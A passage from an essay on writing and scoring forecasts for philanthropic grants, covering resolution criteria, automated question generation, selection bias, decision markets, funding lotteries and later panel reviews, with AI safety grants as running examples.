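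Small words such as "in" and "by" can change how a prediction is judged. In a footnote to the copy of his essay on Open Philanthropy's website, Muehlhauser describes a 1975 forecast about the antennas that deep-space communication stations would have in 1985. The researchers he had commissioned read it as a forecast of when the stations would first have those antennas, and marked it wrong by 13 years because the stations already had them in 1972. An investigator can prevent this by giving start and end dates, and by saying whether the prediction must first come true in that period or be true on its last day.

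#### The source and the judge

The number of Americans over 14 in 2000 was a definite fact, but the researchers who needed it couldn't find it. The investigator should therefore name a source, and a fallback, that will probably still exist on the resolution date and contain the fact in the form she needs. An official register or a set of audited accounts is a better choice than a project's website, because the institution responsible for it has its own reasons to maintain it.

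Metaculus asks question writers whether they care about the source itself or about the truth. A question about when the World Health Organization will declare a pandemic over is about the organization's decision, so no other source can settle it. A question about whether a year was the hottest on record "according to NASA" is probably about the temperature, so another agency's figures could replace NASA's. Metaculus assumes the writer wants the truth unless she says otherwise. If the funder must produce the source, as in GiveWell's case, the investigator should schedule the analysis when she writes the prediction and say what happens to the prediction if the analysis isn't done.

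The prediction should name its judge by role, such as "the head of the AI policy program", because any particular person may have left in five years. Ideally the role isn't the investigator's own. Prieto reports that staff who manage the database can rarely score predictions themselves, because the facts are detailed and usually come from the investigator's contact with the grantee. A funder could have the investigator collect the facts and a colleague give the verdict.

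Muehlhauser writes that most of Open Philanthropy's forecasting questions are imprecise, because the factors that matter most to a grant decision are often impossible or too much work to state exactly. For imprecise claims, he suggests a "human judge" approach. The investigator writes down the claim, her reasons and some examples of what would and wouldn't count. She then names a judge or panel and predicts their verdict.

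Metaculus once named two people to decide whether either of two groups had produced "fairly convincing evidence" of a new kind of nuclear reaction by the end of 2018. A panel of three physicists would vote if the two disagreed. Using judges can be expensive, and forecasters must then partly guess how the judges think and whether they will be able and willing to serve.

#### Changed names, partial success and annulment

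Institutions can change before a long-term prediction is settled. A 2018 prediction that "Open Philanthropy" would still be funding a grantee in 2026 names an organization now called Coefficient Giving. Adding a phrase such as "or any body that takes over its work" covers most such changes.

Partial success also needs a rule. A prediction that a grantee will get at least ten signatories is false if the grantee gets nine. The investigator should say so in advance or add a second prediction with a lower threshold.

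Some predictions can't fairly be judged true or false. Metaculus labels a question "Ambiguous" if nobody can establish what happened, and "Annulled" if the facts are clear but one of the question's assumptions has failed. It scores neither. A conditional question is also annulled if its condition is never met. A funder can treat both kinds as annulled, as long as the judge records the reason. But the investigator should list the grounds for annulment at the start, so that she can't later use annulment to remove her failures. For example, a prediction about the deception detector should be annulled if the funder never pays grant A, but it is false if the team takes the money and then breaks up.

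#### Delays

GiveWell concluded from its review that it and the organizations it works with are often too optimistic about timelines. With a single deadline, a project that finishes six months late gets the same verdict as one that never finishes. The investigator can distinguish the two by giving the same claim a probability for each of two dates, for instance 30% by the end of 2029 and 45% by the end of 2031. She could also predict the date itself, as in Metaculus questions where forecasters spread their probability over a range of dates.

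The forecaster should also set the date for judging a prediction later than its deadline, because reports and accounts often appear months after the events they describe. GiveWell notes that it can still compare its dispenser prediction with the estimate when that arrives. With a rule about late data, GiveWell would have known in advance whether that comparison counts towards its score.

#### The intent

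Even careful wording will miss something, so the investigator should add a sentence on what she wants to learn. Metaculus gives intent little weight. It likens its criteria to a legal contract and follows the written text whenever it can, because many forecasters compete on the same question and those who read the text reasonably shouldn't lose points. But in the discussion of *Ambiguity in prediction market resolution is harmful*, one contributor complains that Metaculus questions with a fairly clear answer sometimes resolve differently on a technicality.

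A funder usually has only one forecaster for each prediction, so fairness between competitors matters less. The funder could let the judge follow the text where it is clear and consult the intent where it isn't. If following a clear text leads to an absurd score, the judge can still score the prediction as written and explain the problem in the comments column. Any later clarification should include a date and a name, as in the change log of Metaculus' *Question template*, so that readers can see whether someone changed the terms when the result was already becoming clear.

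### Rewriting a prediction for grant B

Suppose the policy group in grant B, which presses for independent audits of AI developers, works in one American state. The grant starts in January 2027, and the investigator begins with this:

> There will be meaningful progress on AI audits within three years. (60%)

Her first change is to name an event.

> The state will pass a law requiring AI audits within three years. (25%)

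The tighter wording prevents an argument over whether a hearing, a speech or a voluntary pledge is "meaningful progress". The investigator's probability drops sharply because her original 60% included all of those outcomes. Whenever she tightens the wording, she needs to estimate the probability again, because the old estimate was for a different claim.

Next she fixes the dates and defines the terms.

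> Between January 1, 2027 and December 31, 2029, a bill will become law in the state that requires at least one AI developer to have its safety measures examined every year by an organization it does not own or control. (20%)

The dates fix when the three years begin. "Become law" excludes a bill that both chambers pass but the governor successfully vetoes. The definition of an audit excludes a developer's internal review. It also excludes a law about checking hiring software for bias, although many people would call such a check an AI audit.

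In the third stage, she leaves the claim alone and adds a source and a judge.

> The funder's head of research will judge the prediction by March 31, 2030, using the state's official publication of new laws or, if that is unavailable, the legislature's record of the bill. If the head of research post no longer exists, the chief executive will appoint a judge who did not work on the grant.

Without these lines, the investigator might rely on the group's own annual report, or might leave by 2030 with nobody responsible for checking. The official publication also makes it easier to judge the prediction false. It lists every new law, so the judge can confirm that none qualifies, whereas a news search might miss one that does.

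In the last stage she adds the intent and rules for awkward cases. Writing down the intent makes her notice a fault in her second version, which a law covering one tiny company would satisfy. *Best practices for question writing* calls this kind of loophole a "spurious resolution". The final text, to which the source and judge above still apply, is:

> Between January 1, 2027 and December 31, 2029, the state will adopt a law or binding agency rule that requires every developer of an AI model costing over $100 million to train to have an organization it does not own or control examine its safety measures every year (15%). The state will adopt such a law or rule between January 1, 2027 and December 31, 2031, to be judged by March 31, 2032 (25%). A law counts once it is adopted, even if the first examination is due later or a court suspends the law. A law that lets developers choose an internal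 review instead does not count. Rules from a successor agency count. The predictions are annulled only if the funder never pays the grant. They are intended to show whether the state will make developers of the most capable AI models accept outside checks on their safety.

The second date keeps a delay in the legislature from being mistaken for opposition. The other rules prevent disputes over partial success and stop the investigator from throwing out a disappointing result. The note on intent helps with cases she didn't foresee. If the legislature defines the largest models by computing power instead of cost, for example, the judge can ask whether the law covers the developers she had in mind.

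The resulting prediction is too long for a table cell. Metaculus' *Question writing* recommends moving such detail into fine print, under a title that still matches the conditions. Here, the title could be "The state will require independent safety audits of the largest AI developers by the end of 2029." An investigator won't have time to do this for every prediction, so she might do it only for the few that will affect a renewal. Even the final version predicts only that the law will exist, regardless of who brings it about.

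### Automated question writing

AI systems can now take over some of this drafting. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, describe a system that writes forecasting questions and later resolves them. The researchers work for the company FutureSearch, and Coefficient Giving supported the project. Their aim was to produce test questions for AI forecasters. The system uses agents, which are language models that can search the web and take several steps on their own:

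1. The researchers supplied 2,500 "seeds", 2,000 of them news articles and 500 of them explanations of company revenue forecasts.
2. An agent researched each seed and proposed between one and seven rough questions, for a total of 14,073.
3. Another agent added precise criteria to each question.
4. Separate agents rated each question's quality, its ambiguity and whether an agent would be able to resolve it. Only questions with the top rating on all three went forward.
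5. The system removed duplicates, which left 1,499 questions, about one draft in nine.

Web search was essential. In earlier trials without it, models invented sources and asked whether events would happen on dates that had already changed.

In January 2026, three agents resolved each question, and another model broke the tie when they disagreed, which happened on 131 questions. An expert forecaster then resolved a random 100 by hand:

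| Fault | Found in the sample | Estimated rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question should have been annulled | 3 of 100 | 3.9% | 1.1% to 8.4% |
| Automatic verdict was wrong | 4 of 100 | 4.9% | 1.6% to 9.8% |

The estimates are slightly higher than the raw counts because the researchers started by assuming every possible rate was equally likely, which has the same effect as adding one fault and one success to the sample. Two of the four wrong verdicts should have been annulments, and the other two had yes and no reversed.

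Bosse and colleagues compare the 3.9% with an annulment rate of about 8% on Metaculus, where people write the questions. But 8% lies inside their interval, so the sample is too small to show that the system does better. Annulments may also understate the problems with the wording, because a badly worded question can still get an undisputed verdict if events turn out clearly enough. Outside forecasters who read 149 of the questions rejected 12, or 8.1%, as ambiguous or otherwise flawed. A later paper that reuses the questions, *Evaluating strategic reasoning in forecasting agents*, applied conservative filters for ambiguity, wrong verdicts and mismatched timing, and kept 1,417 of the 1,499.

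For a funder, the study's main limitation is its short time horizon. The system wrote its questions around the start of October 2025, and all of them were about events before the end of that year. Even over that short period, three questions should have been annulled because data was unavailable. For two of them, the permitted sources never published the required figures. For the third, a US government shutdown stopped the collection of data. Better drafting could have prevented the first two failures, but a failure like the third becomes more likely the longer a question runs. If 1% of sources failed every three months, 18% would fail within five years (1 − 0.99²⁰). One case in a hundred is far too little evidence to establish that rate, but the calculation shows how a negligible risk over three months can become a substantial one over five years. Newer models may make fewer mistakes than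 those in the study, but they still couldn't resolve a question that depends on data nobody collected.

The researchers' observations support two of the drafting rules. Questions about whether a large institution would carry out an announced plan within three months almost always resolved to no, which is a good reason to give a slow process a second date. The agents also had trouble establishing that something obscure had not happened. One question was whether the US Treasury would add at least five Venezuela-related names to its sanctions list under certain orders. The agents found no reports of it and got the verdict wrong, because a lack of search results doesn't show that the list is unchanged. A judge in 2030 could make the same mistake about grant B if she searched the news instead of the official publication of laws.

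Bosse and colleagues tested the system on questions that were mostly about public events, not on predictions about grants. A grant prediction often depends on facts that only the grantee knows, and Prieto lists confidentiality among the obstacles to letting outsiders write or judge Open Philanthropy's predictions. A funder could still use the separate ambiguity check by asking a colleague, or a model approved for confidential material, to look for two reasonable readings of each prediction.

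There is little direct evidence on wording over longer periods. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) covers 111 questions that Open Philanthropy commissioned in 2019, with horizons from six months to more than six years. By June 2023, 69 had unambiguous results. Some of the others weren't due yet, and the analysis doesn't separate those from questions that had become impossible to judge.

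*Expert Political Judgment*, Philip Tetlock's study of expert forecasts, is a more encouraging example. Its questions covered periods of up to 25 years. According to Muehlhauser, Tetlock worded them precisely enough that the outcomes could be judged without controversy, and gave each a set of answers that covered every possibility without overlapping. One question was whether defense spending, as a share of a nation's expenditure, would rise, fall or stay about the same over ten years. Governments already publish such figures, but nobody routinely publishes which AI developers use a particular deception detector. The investigator of grant A would therefore have to arrange for the evidence herself, perhaps by asking likely users at the start whether they would later confirm that they had used it.

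## Can a prediction capture what the grant itself changed?

A prediction about a single grant can't capture what the grant changed, because the funder sees what happens either with the grant or without it, never both. To capture what the policy group in grant B contributes to an audit rule, the investigator would have to predict the chance of a rule in each case. She might put it at 35% with the grant and 15% without it, a gain of 20 points. If the funder pays, the judge can score the 35% but not the 15%, because no source can report what would have happened without the grant.

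Her score therefore doesn't depend on whether she got the difference right. A skeptical colleague who expects the group to achieve nothing, and puts the chance at 35% with or without the grant, will get the same score. They disagree about whether the grant was worth making, and they can't learn from the result who was right.

Both figures are still worth writing down. To estimate the chance without the grant, the investigator has to ask who else is pushing for the same rule, and a colleague can then dispute her answer. A funder could also score the figures by how close they are to another capable group's forecasts, a method called reciprocal scoring, but that only compares one judgment with another.

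### How selection can look like an effect

A funder with hundreds of grants might hope to measure the effect of its grants by comparing the projects it funded with those it turned down. Suppose 200 teams apply. Half are strong and succeed 60% of the time, and half are weak and succeed 20% of the time. Funding doesn't change either rate. The funder judges teams fairly well, so it funds 80% of the strong ones and 20% of the weak ones.

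| | Strong teams | Weak teams | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Funded | 80 | 20 | 48 + 4 = 52 | 52% |
| Not funded | 20 | 80 | 12 + 16 = 28 | 28% |

Funded projects succeed 24 points more often, although the grants achieved nothing. The whole gap comes from the funder's choice of teams.

Statisticians have separate notations for the two quantities confused in this comparison. P(success | funded) is the chance that a project succeeds given that it received funding, which is 52% here. P(success | do(fund)) is the chance that a project succeeds if someone funds it regardless of its quality, which is 40% here because half of all teams are strong. The chance is also 40% if someone withholds the money regardless of quality, so the true effect of funding is zero.

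A funder can misjudge what its grants changed even when its forecasts are well calibrated. Suppose 52 of the 100 projects it funds succeed, and 52 would also have succeeded without the grants. Of the projects it rejects, 28% succeed. A forecaster who gives every project a 52% chance if funded and a 28% chance if not will be perfectly calibrated on both, because only the rejected projects test the 28% forecast. For the funded projects that forecast is 24 points too low, so the grants appear to raise the success rate by 24 points when they didn't raise it at all.

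Selection can also hide a real benefit. *Mantic Monday 11/15* gives the example of mask mandates, which governments tend to impose when a pandemic is severe. A good forecaster should therefore predict more deaths with a mandate than without one, even if masks save lives. A funder that looks for neglected projects would have the same problem. Suppose money now raises every team's chance of success by 10 points, but the funder backs only 20% of strong teams, which can find money elsewhere, and 80% of weak ones. Funded projects would succeed 38% of the time and the others 52%, so the grants would appear to do harm even though they help every team that receives one.

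The funder can correct for whatever it has recorded. If it had noted which teams were strong, it could compare strong teams with strong teams, and in the first example it would find 60% in both groups. It can't correct for an impression an investigator formed in an interview and never wrote down.

### Conditional predictions and decision markets

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, so the price serves as a probability. The economist Robin Hanson proposed in 1999 that decision-makers run one market for each option, an arrangement known as a decision market. For grant A, a funder could open one market on whether an AI developer will use the detector if the funder pays, and another on whether one will if the funder refuses. Once the funder has decided, it cancels the market for the option it rejected and returns the traders' money. A pair of conditional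 predictions in a grant write-up works the same way, but without money.

Annulment seems fair, but it can reward lying, as Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014), in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, show with a company choosing between solar and wind energy. The company will invest in whichever has the higher forecast chance of profit. An expert is the last person to trade, and the company will pay her according to how much she improves the existing forecast:

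| | Existing forecast of profit | Expert's belief |
|---|---|---|
| Solar | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Wind | 2/5 | 2/5 |

If she honestly lowers the solar forecast to 1/3, the company picks wind and annuls the solar market. She earns nothing, because she had no correction to make to the wind forecast. If she also falsely claims that wind has no chance of profit, the company picks solar, which she believes is the worse investment. It then annuls the wind market, which contains her lie, and pays her for correcting the solar forecast. Under the example's scoring rule, her expected score is 2/9 instead of zero.

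An investigator could be tempted in the same way. If she knows one applicant well and wants her score to reflect that knowledge, she gains by making the rival look hopeless.

#### Why every option needs some chance

Othman and Sandholm showed in 2010 that no decision rule that picks one option with certainty gives an expert a strict incentive to be honest about all the options. Chen and colleagues later found that a decision market must have a positive chance of choosing each option to provide that incentive. They argue that an expert has no reason to be accurate about an option the decision-maker will never try, because nothing she says about it can affect her score.

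A positive chance is also enough, provided that the decision-maker divides each score by the chance of the option that it chose. Let $\phi_a$ be the chance of choosing option *a* and $S_a$ the score that the forecast for that option would earn. The expected payment is:

$$\sum_a \phi_a \times \frac{E[S_a]}{\phi_a} = \sum_a E[S_a]$$

Giving more weight to less likely options cancels out their lower chance of being chosen, so the forecaster expects the same score as if the decision-maker had tried every option. Chen and colleagues compare this to a teaching assistant who has time to grade only one question on each test. If every question has some chance of being graded, and the less likely ones count for more, students have no reason to neglect any of them.

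Suppose a funder wants to make a grant but leaves a 1% chance of refusing. It must multiply the score for the "without the grant" forecast by 100. If the investigator said 20% and the project succeeds without the money, her squared error of 0.64 becomes a penalty of 64. In the other 99% of cases, that forecast carries no penalty. Her score is correct on average, but one unlucky draw can outweigh her scores from a career of ordinary forecasts. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) criticizes this approach for its highly variable rewards and the large worst-case losses for whoever pays those rewards. It proposes that the decision-maker ask for forecasts about a proxy instead and then decide without randomizing.

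According to *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021), forecasters need only trust that every option has some chance of being chosen, and they don't have to know the exact chances. That trust may be hard to earn, because a funder that has just learned that a project is poor must still be willing to draw lots and perhaps pay for it. The proof also assumes that forecasters don't care which option is chosen, but an investigator who has spent two months on a grant usually does.

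Chen and colleagues propose avoiding the lottery by asking one expert for a recommendation and paying her a share of the resulting profit, so that her interests match the company's. This method works for only one expert at a time, and a funder whose benefit is twenty years away has no profit to share.

### The dispute over whether conditional markets can guide decisions

Hanson calls government by decision markets "futarchy". In *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* (2025), the blogger Dynomight argued that it can't work as usually described, because conditional markets estimate P(success | funded) when a decision-maker needs P(success | do(fund)). The objection goes back at least to a 2015 post, *Prediction Markets are Confounded*.

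One of Dynomight's examples is a market on Tesla's share price if the board fires Elon Musk. Traders might believe a new chief executive would do slightly better, but they might also have heard that the chair of the board hates Musk enough to damage the company. Firing him would suggest the rumor was true, so the forecast price if he is fired could be low even if firing him would help. Likewise, if outsiders forecast how grant A will turn out if it is funded, they will assume the funder saw something good in the confidential file.

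It might seem that the problem would disappear if the market itself made the decision. Dynomight's answer is a thought experiment with two coins:

- Coin A lands heads 60% of the time.
- Coin B always lands the same way. Traders put a 59% chance on heads and a 41% chance on tails.

The organizer will flip whichever coin has the higher price, pay $1 per contract if it lands heads, and cancel the other market. A trader who expects people to discover whether coin B always lands heads or always lands tails should pay more for it than for coin A. She will win if it always lands heads, and if it always lands tails, its price will collapse and she will get her money back.

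Dynomight also argues that no change to the payments can fix this as long as the organizer annuls any market whose price ends below some level. Two traders may agree about what happens if the market goes ahead but disagree about what would have happened otherwise. Every payment formula gives them the same expected payment, so they bid the same amount. The skeptical colleague's score for grant B is identical for the same reason. The result agrees with the theorem of Chen and colleagues, since an option that the organizer is certain to annul has no chance of being tested.

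Bolton Bailey, a user of the prediction site Manifold, set up the coin market and promised to reveal coin B's nature a day before it closed. According to *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*, traders soon pushed coin B to about 90%.

Hanson's reply, *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, accepts that such prices are badly biased but attributes the bias to new information arriving after traders set a price and before someone makes the decision. He says he has warned about this since 1999. He proposes letting people with inside information trade, announcing a decision just before making it, or making some decisions at random.

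In Bailey's market the bias did no harm at the close, because by then everybody knew which coin was better. A variant that Hanson quotes from Dynomight is more troublesome. Each day there is a 1-in-30 chance that the market resolves at once and a 1-in-30 chance that the organizer reveals coin B's nature, so the decision is as likely to come before the information as after it. If coin B has a chance *q* of being the heads coin, a trader who doesn't mind risk would pay a price *u* that satisfies:

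$$u = \tfrac{1}{2}q + \tfrac{1}{2}\left[q + (1-q)\,u\right], \qquad\text{so}\qquad u = \frac{2q}{1+q}$$

The term (1 − *q*)*u* is the refund she gets if the coin comes up tails. At 59% the price is 74 cents. A coin B with a 45% chance of heads would trade at 62 cents, above coin A's price, so anyone who followed the prices could pick an option 15 points worse. Hanson would prevent this by opening a new market before each possible decision, with the options of choosing coin A, choosing coin B, or waiting.

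Hanson's remedies would work where a funder can apply them, but normal grantmaking is close to the sequence he describes as harmful. Outsiders forecast from a public proposal, the investigator then interviews the team and calls its references, and the funder decides. A funder that wants conditional forecasts should therefore collect them after the investigation, from people who have read the whole file. This removes much of the selection problem from the forecasts, but the funder will still never see what would have happened under the option it rejects.

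Long delays create another problem for real-money markets. *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate* points out that traders have little reason to correct prices in a market that is slow to resolve, especially one likely to be annulled, when a savings account pays 4%. At that rate a dollar grows to $2.19 in twenty years, so unless the market paid interest, a trader certain that a contract would pay a dollar in twenty years would offer only about 46 cents for it.

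### FutureSearch's forecasts for 18 proposals

FutureSearch's *Forecasting the outcomes of philanthropic grants* (2026) tries to estimate the difference directly. FutureSearch sells the AI forecaster it used, so the exercise also demonstrates its product. In late July 2026, the company collected 18 AI safety proposals seeking donations. For each one, it forecast an outcome at three levels of giving: nothing, part of the remaining request, and all of it. The 54 forecasts cost $57 in total, and the forecaster ran an average of 78 searches per proposal.

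All the forecasts are uptake predictions based on one general question, which the judge must answer from public records: will an identifiable person or organization outside the project do something costly by the end of 2028 that relies on work the project produced after August 1, 2026? The company made the question specific to each proposal and left out projects that didn't fit, such as shared offices.

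| Proposal | Outcome by the end of 2028 | Full request | Chance at $0 | Chance at full request | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 250 parliamentarians from G7 countries outside the US, or from the European Parliament, back its campaign statements | $1M | 39% | 70% | 31 |
| Evitable | Two national politicians or civil-society groups join or cite its campaigns | $1.49M | 57% | 83% | 26 |
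| Apart Research | Two outside safety groups build on or cite its new research | $820,000 | 37% | 59% | 22 |
| Token taxes | An official document or proceeding cites its policy memo | $370,000 | 41% | 62% | 21 |
| Palisade Research | Two congressional hearings or US government publications cite its new findings | $1.13M | 40% | 59% | 19 |
| AI Digest | Government bodies, national outlets or policy processes cite it three times | $682,000 | 47% | 65% | 18 |
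| Center on Long-Term Risk | Two outside publications build on its new research | $400,000 | 38% | 55% | 17 |
| GPAI Policy Lab | An outside body uses, pilots or cites its new technical work | $2.47M | 11% | 27% | 16 |
| Foresight Institute AI Nodes | Outside safety groups adopt two of its residents' outputs | $503,000 | 16% | 29% | 13 |
| World-models research (Thane Ruthenis) | A recognized safety group adopts his new outputs | $200,000 | 21% | 34% | 13 |
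| Understanding Trust (Abram Demski) | Two safety groups adopt his research | $144,000 | 22% | 33% | 11 |
| Transluce | Two leading AI developers or safety institutes document its tools in official evaluations | $1.96M | 21% | 31% | 10 |
| AI Safety Camp | Recognized safety groups adopt two of its outputs | $50,000 | 16% | 26% | 10 |
| Forethought | Two official policy documents cite its new research as a basis for action | $2.9M | 12% | 21% | 9 |
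| AI Futures Project | Officials use its new materials in two government settings | $456,000 | 43% | 52% | 9 |
| PauseAI US | Ten members of Congress sign its public letter | $450,000 | 7% | 15% | 8 |
| Timaeus | Two outside safety groups use or extend its methods | $589,000 | 46% | 49% | 3 |
| Tarbell Center for AI Journalism | Two official government proceedings cite journalism it supported | $171,000 | 78% | 81% | 3 |

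The gains run from 3 to 31 points, with a median of 13. FutureSearch warns against using them to rank the proposals, because the outcomes differ in value and the requests differ in size. ControlAI has the largest gain, but AI Safety Camp's gain of 10 points for $50,000 is over six times as large per dollar.

The company's explanation for ControlAI shows roughly how the forecaster estimates a gain. The campaign had between 120 and 130 qualifying signatures and needed about four more a month for 29 months to reach 250. The forecaster estimated that $250,000 would add 25 to 45 signatures to what the group would collect anyway. It put the chance of reaching 250 at 54% with $250,000 and 70% with the full $1 million.

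Some of the other gains depend heavily on how the outcome is worded. According to the FutureSearch rationales, AI developers already use Transluce's tools privately but rarely mention it in official evaluations. Funding would raise the forecast mainly by helping Transluce press for fuller disclosure, so part of its 10-point gain would come from better documentation of existing use. Most of the GPAI Policy Lab's gain comes from speed. Full funding would probably deliver prototypes between late 2027 and mid-2028, just early enough for an outside body to act before the deadline. If the grant only moved adoption from 2029 to 2028, that would still count as a complete success.

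FutureSearch also gave three of the proposals to Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose AI agent, with the same background and instruction to consider the effect of the donation. For the chance at $0, Claude gave 25% for Transluce, 55% for ControlAI and 28% for the GPAI Policy Lab, while FutureSearch's forecaster gave 21%, 39% and 11%. The differences for ControlAI and the GPAI Policy Lab, 16 and 17 points, are larger than the median gain. The gains may still be right, since a forecaster who is too optimistic about a project may be too optimistic at every level of funding. Neither forecaster was clearly more reliable, because Claude had accepted ControlAI's own count of its supporters and FutureSearch's forecaster had missed evidence in the GPAI Policy Lab's favor.

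#### Which of these numbers can anyone check?

At most 18 of the 54 probabilities can ever be checked, one for each proposal, and none of the 18 gains can be. If a donor funds none of the proposals, the judge can score the 18 forecasts that assumed $0 in funding in 2029. If the donor pays one request in full, the judge can score the full-funding forecast for that project and must annul its other two.

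The combined results won't be much help in measuring the gains either. The forecasts imply about 5.9 successes if the donor funds nobody and 8.5 if the donor funds everybody. Even if the projects succeeded or failed independently, chance would typically move the total by about two, so seven successes would fit either set of forecasts.

FutureSearch says it trusts the forecaster for having beaten leading off-the-shelf agents on thousands of other questions. This is the company's own claim, and skill at predicting events doesn't prove skill at predicting the difference a grant makes. The forecaster that gives 52% and 28% in the selection example would also have an excellent record at predicting events.

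### When another funder would have paid

A sound estimate of the chance of an outcome without a grant must account for other funders. In FutureSearch's exercise, $0 means that this donor gives nothing, but others may still give. This assumption explains some of the small gains. After first asking for money, Timaeus had merged into a large new nonprofit, so its work no longer depended on the donation. The Tarbell Center already had a budget of several million dollars.

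The correction for other funders can be large. Suppose grant A's detector has a 30% chance of finding a user if somebody pays for the project and a 10% chance if nobody does. An investigator who ignores other funders would claim a gain of 20 percentage points. If there is a 70% chance that another funder would pay the full cost, the chance without her grant is 24% (0.7 × 30% + 0.3 × 10%), and the gain falls to 6 points.

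If the other funder would have paid for grant A, her grant frees that funder's $1 million for something else, so the rest of the money isn't necessarily wasted. The benefit depends on what the other funder buys with it. That project may be better or worse than grant A, and she can't learn which from a prediction about grant A.

A grant can also change how much other funders give. FutureSearch notes that full funding for Abram Demski's research might crowd out later grants, while a large public donation to ControlAI could encourage other donors to give. Before estimating the gain from a grant, an investigator should therefore ask likely co-funders what they would do if she rejected the application. The applicant is a less reliable source because it has a reason to claim that nobody else will pay.

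### Funding by lottery

A funder can measure the average effect of its grants if it awards some of them by lottery. In a partial lottery, reviewers accept the clearly good applications, reject the clearly poor ones, and draw lots among those they can't separate. Strong and weak teams in the lottery are then equally likely to win. In the selection example, a lottery among all 200 teams would on average produce a 40% success rate among both winners and losers, correctly showing that the money had no effect.

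The difference between winners and losers also allows for substitution, because some of the losers will find money elsewhere, just as they would after an ordinary rejection. The lottery satisfies the condition for honest forecasts too, since every project in it has a real chance of both results. An investigator can now write a resolvable prediction about the effect of the grants, for example:

> By December 31, 2031, the share of projects that an outside organization has used will be at least 5 points higher among lottery winners than among losers. (55%)

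Its main weakness is the number of projects that the lottery needs. To detect a rise in the success rate from *p*₁ to *p*₂ with 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of noticing a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group must contain about:

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\left[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

| Success without the grant | Success with the grant | Projects needed in each group |
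|---|---|---|
| 30% | 50% | 90 |
| 30% | 40% | 350 |
| 30% | 35% | 1,370 |

Distinguishing a rate of 30% from one of 40% takes about 700 projects in total. A funder with 20 borderline applicants a year would need 35 years to reach that number. If the true gain were about 14 points, the average in FutureSearch's table, a lottery would need roughly 180 projects in each group to detect it, and the table has 18 projects in total. With 50 projects in each group, a true gain of 10 points could easily appear as anything from a loss of 9 points to a gain of 29. The investigator needs to allow for that noise when she assigns a probability to the measured difference.

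Several funders could pool their lotteries if they agreed on what counts as success. If each investigator records a probability before the draw, an analyst can also use these forecasts to account for some of the variation between projects. Open Philanthropy's past forecasts explained about 15% of the variation in results (discrimination of 0.037 out of a possible 0.25). Forecasts that good would reduce the number of projects needed per group from 350 to about 300. That is probably optimistic, because reviewers couldn't tell these applicants apart.

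The funder also has to follow rejected applicants as carefully as funded ones. A rejected team has little reason to answer a questionnaire five years later, so a judge should be able to find the outcome in public records for both groups. The result applies only to borderline applications and might not hold for projects that reviewers accepted outright.

A lottery suits grant A better than grant B. Many research teams can each build a detector, but if three policy groups are pressing the same legislature, any law the lottery winner secures will also be the outcome for the losers. Comparing the groups would then show no difference, even if the winner's grant had been decisive. For either grant, a lottery can show within four years whether funding leads to more outside use, but not whether that use will prevent harm in 2045.

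### Effects too small to forecast

Some grants could be worth making even though their effect on the final outcome is far too small to measure or forecast. Suppose a $1 million grant lowers the risk of a global catastrophe by one in a million, from 10% to 9.9999%. If the catastrophe would kill all eight billion people alive, the grant saves 8,000 lives on average, at a cost of $125 each.

A pair of forecasts can't detect a change this small. Rounding the risk to the nearest tenth of a percentage point may introduce an error 500 times as large as the effect. In a decision market, a trader who noticed that the price left out the effect would gain a ten-thousandth of a cent on each $1 contract. The formula for the lottery gives a required sample of about 1.4 trillion worlds in each group.

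An investigator who claims that a grant reduces the risk of catastrophe by one in a million must have calculated that figure from larger numbers. She might believe that the grant raises the chance that developers adopt a detector by 10 percentage points, and that adoption would reduce the risk by one in 100,000. The product is one in a million, and a tenfold error in either number makes it wrong by a factor of ten. She should record the two numbers separately. Awarding many similar grants by lottery could eventually test the first number, but the second would still depend on an argument about how a catastrophe might happen and whether a detector would stop it.

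## What can settle a prediction when the true outcome comes too late or never?

When a funder can't observe an outcome in time, it can instead have someone judge the work after a few years, when more evidence exists, or score forecasters against one another. Both methods rely on the reasoning that a forecaster predicting the opinion of somebody better informed should state what she herself believes.

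The investigator estimates a 5% chance that grant A, the deception detector, will have its intended impact. On her earlier figures, the outside test has a 23% chance of success. Success would raise her estimate to 17.4%, and failure would lower it to 1.3%. In 2029, after the test, a panel that shares her view of the evidence will state its own probability. She doesn't know which figure the panel will give, but its expected value is 0.23 × 17.4% + 0.77 × 1.3%, which is 5%. If the funder scores her by the squared gap between her figure and the panel's, her best answer is the 5% she believes. The funder can score her in 2029 instead of waiting until 2045.

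The reasoning fails if the panel knows less than she does, or if it is biased in a way she can predict. If she expects a generous panel to say 15% on average, she does better by saying 15% herself.

### Later panels

A panel can also give a verdict in place of a probability, and the investigator then forecasts the verdict. The Federation of American Scientists' pilot did something similar when it asked for impact scores "as judged in 2032". For grant A, such a prediction might read:

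> In June 2032, five researchers who have never worked with the team or the funder will rank the detector against nine other AI safety projects that began between 2026 and 2028. At least three of the five will place it among the top three for reducing harm from deceptive AI. (20%)

Judges can rank projects more consistently than they can score them, because they may disagree about what a 7 out of 10 means, and their standards may rise as the field improves. But a project can rank in the top three even if all ten were useless, so the investigator should also predict whether most of the panel will think the detector reduced the harm at all.

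Each judge should write down a verdict before the panel discusses the prediction, without seeing the investigator's probability. The funder should set aside the judges' fees when it makes the grant. Otherwise a new director in 2032 will have to find money to settle a predecessor's predictions.

After about five years, the judges will know whether the detector worked and who used it, but not how much harm it will prevent by 2045. They also can't observe what would have happened without the grant. A "true" verdict means informed people thought well of the work at that point, so the funder should record it as a panel verdict, separate from any claim about impact.

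### GiveWell's lookbacks

A funder can also do the judging itself by re-estimating a grant's impact once it has better data. GiveWell calls these re-estimates lookbacks and typically does them two to three years after making a grant, according to its *What We’ve Learned from Our First Lookbacks*. Staff talk to the grantee and other people who know the program, review its data and update their own research. They then build a new cost-effectiveness analysis and compare it with the original.

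GiveWell published its first two lookbacks in July 2025, both on programs in Nigeria:

| | New Incentives | Helen Keller Intl |
|---|---|---|
| Program | Small cash payments to caregivers who have children vaccinated | Vitamin A supplements for young children |
| Money examined | $17 million | $5.5 million of a $7.5 million grant |
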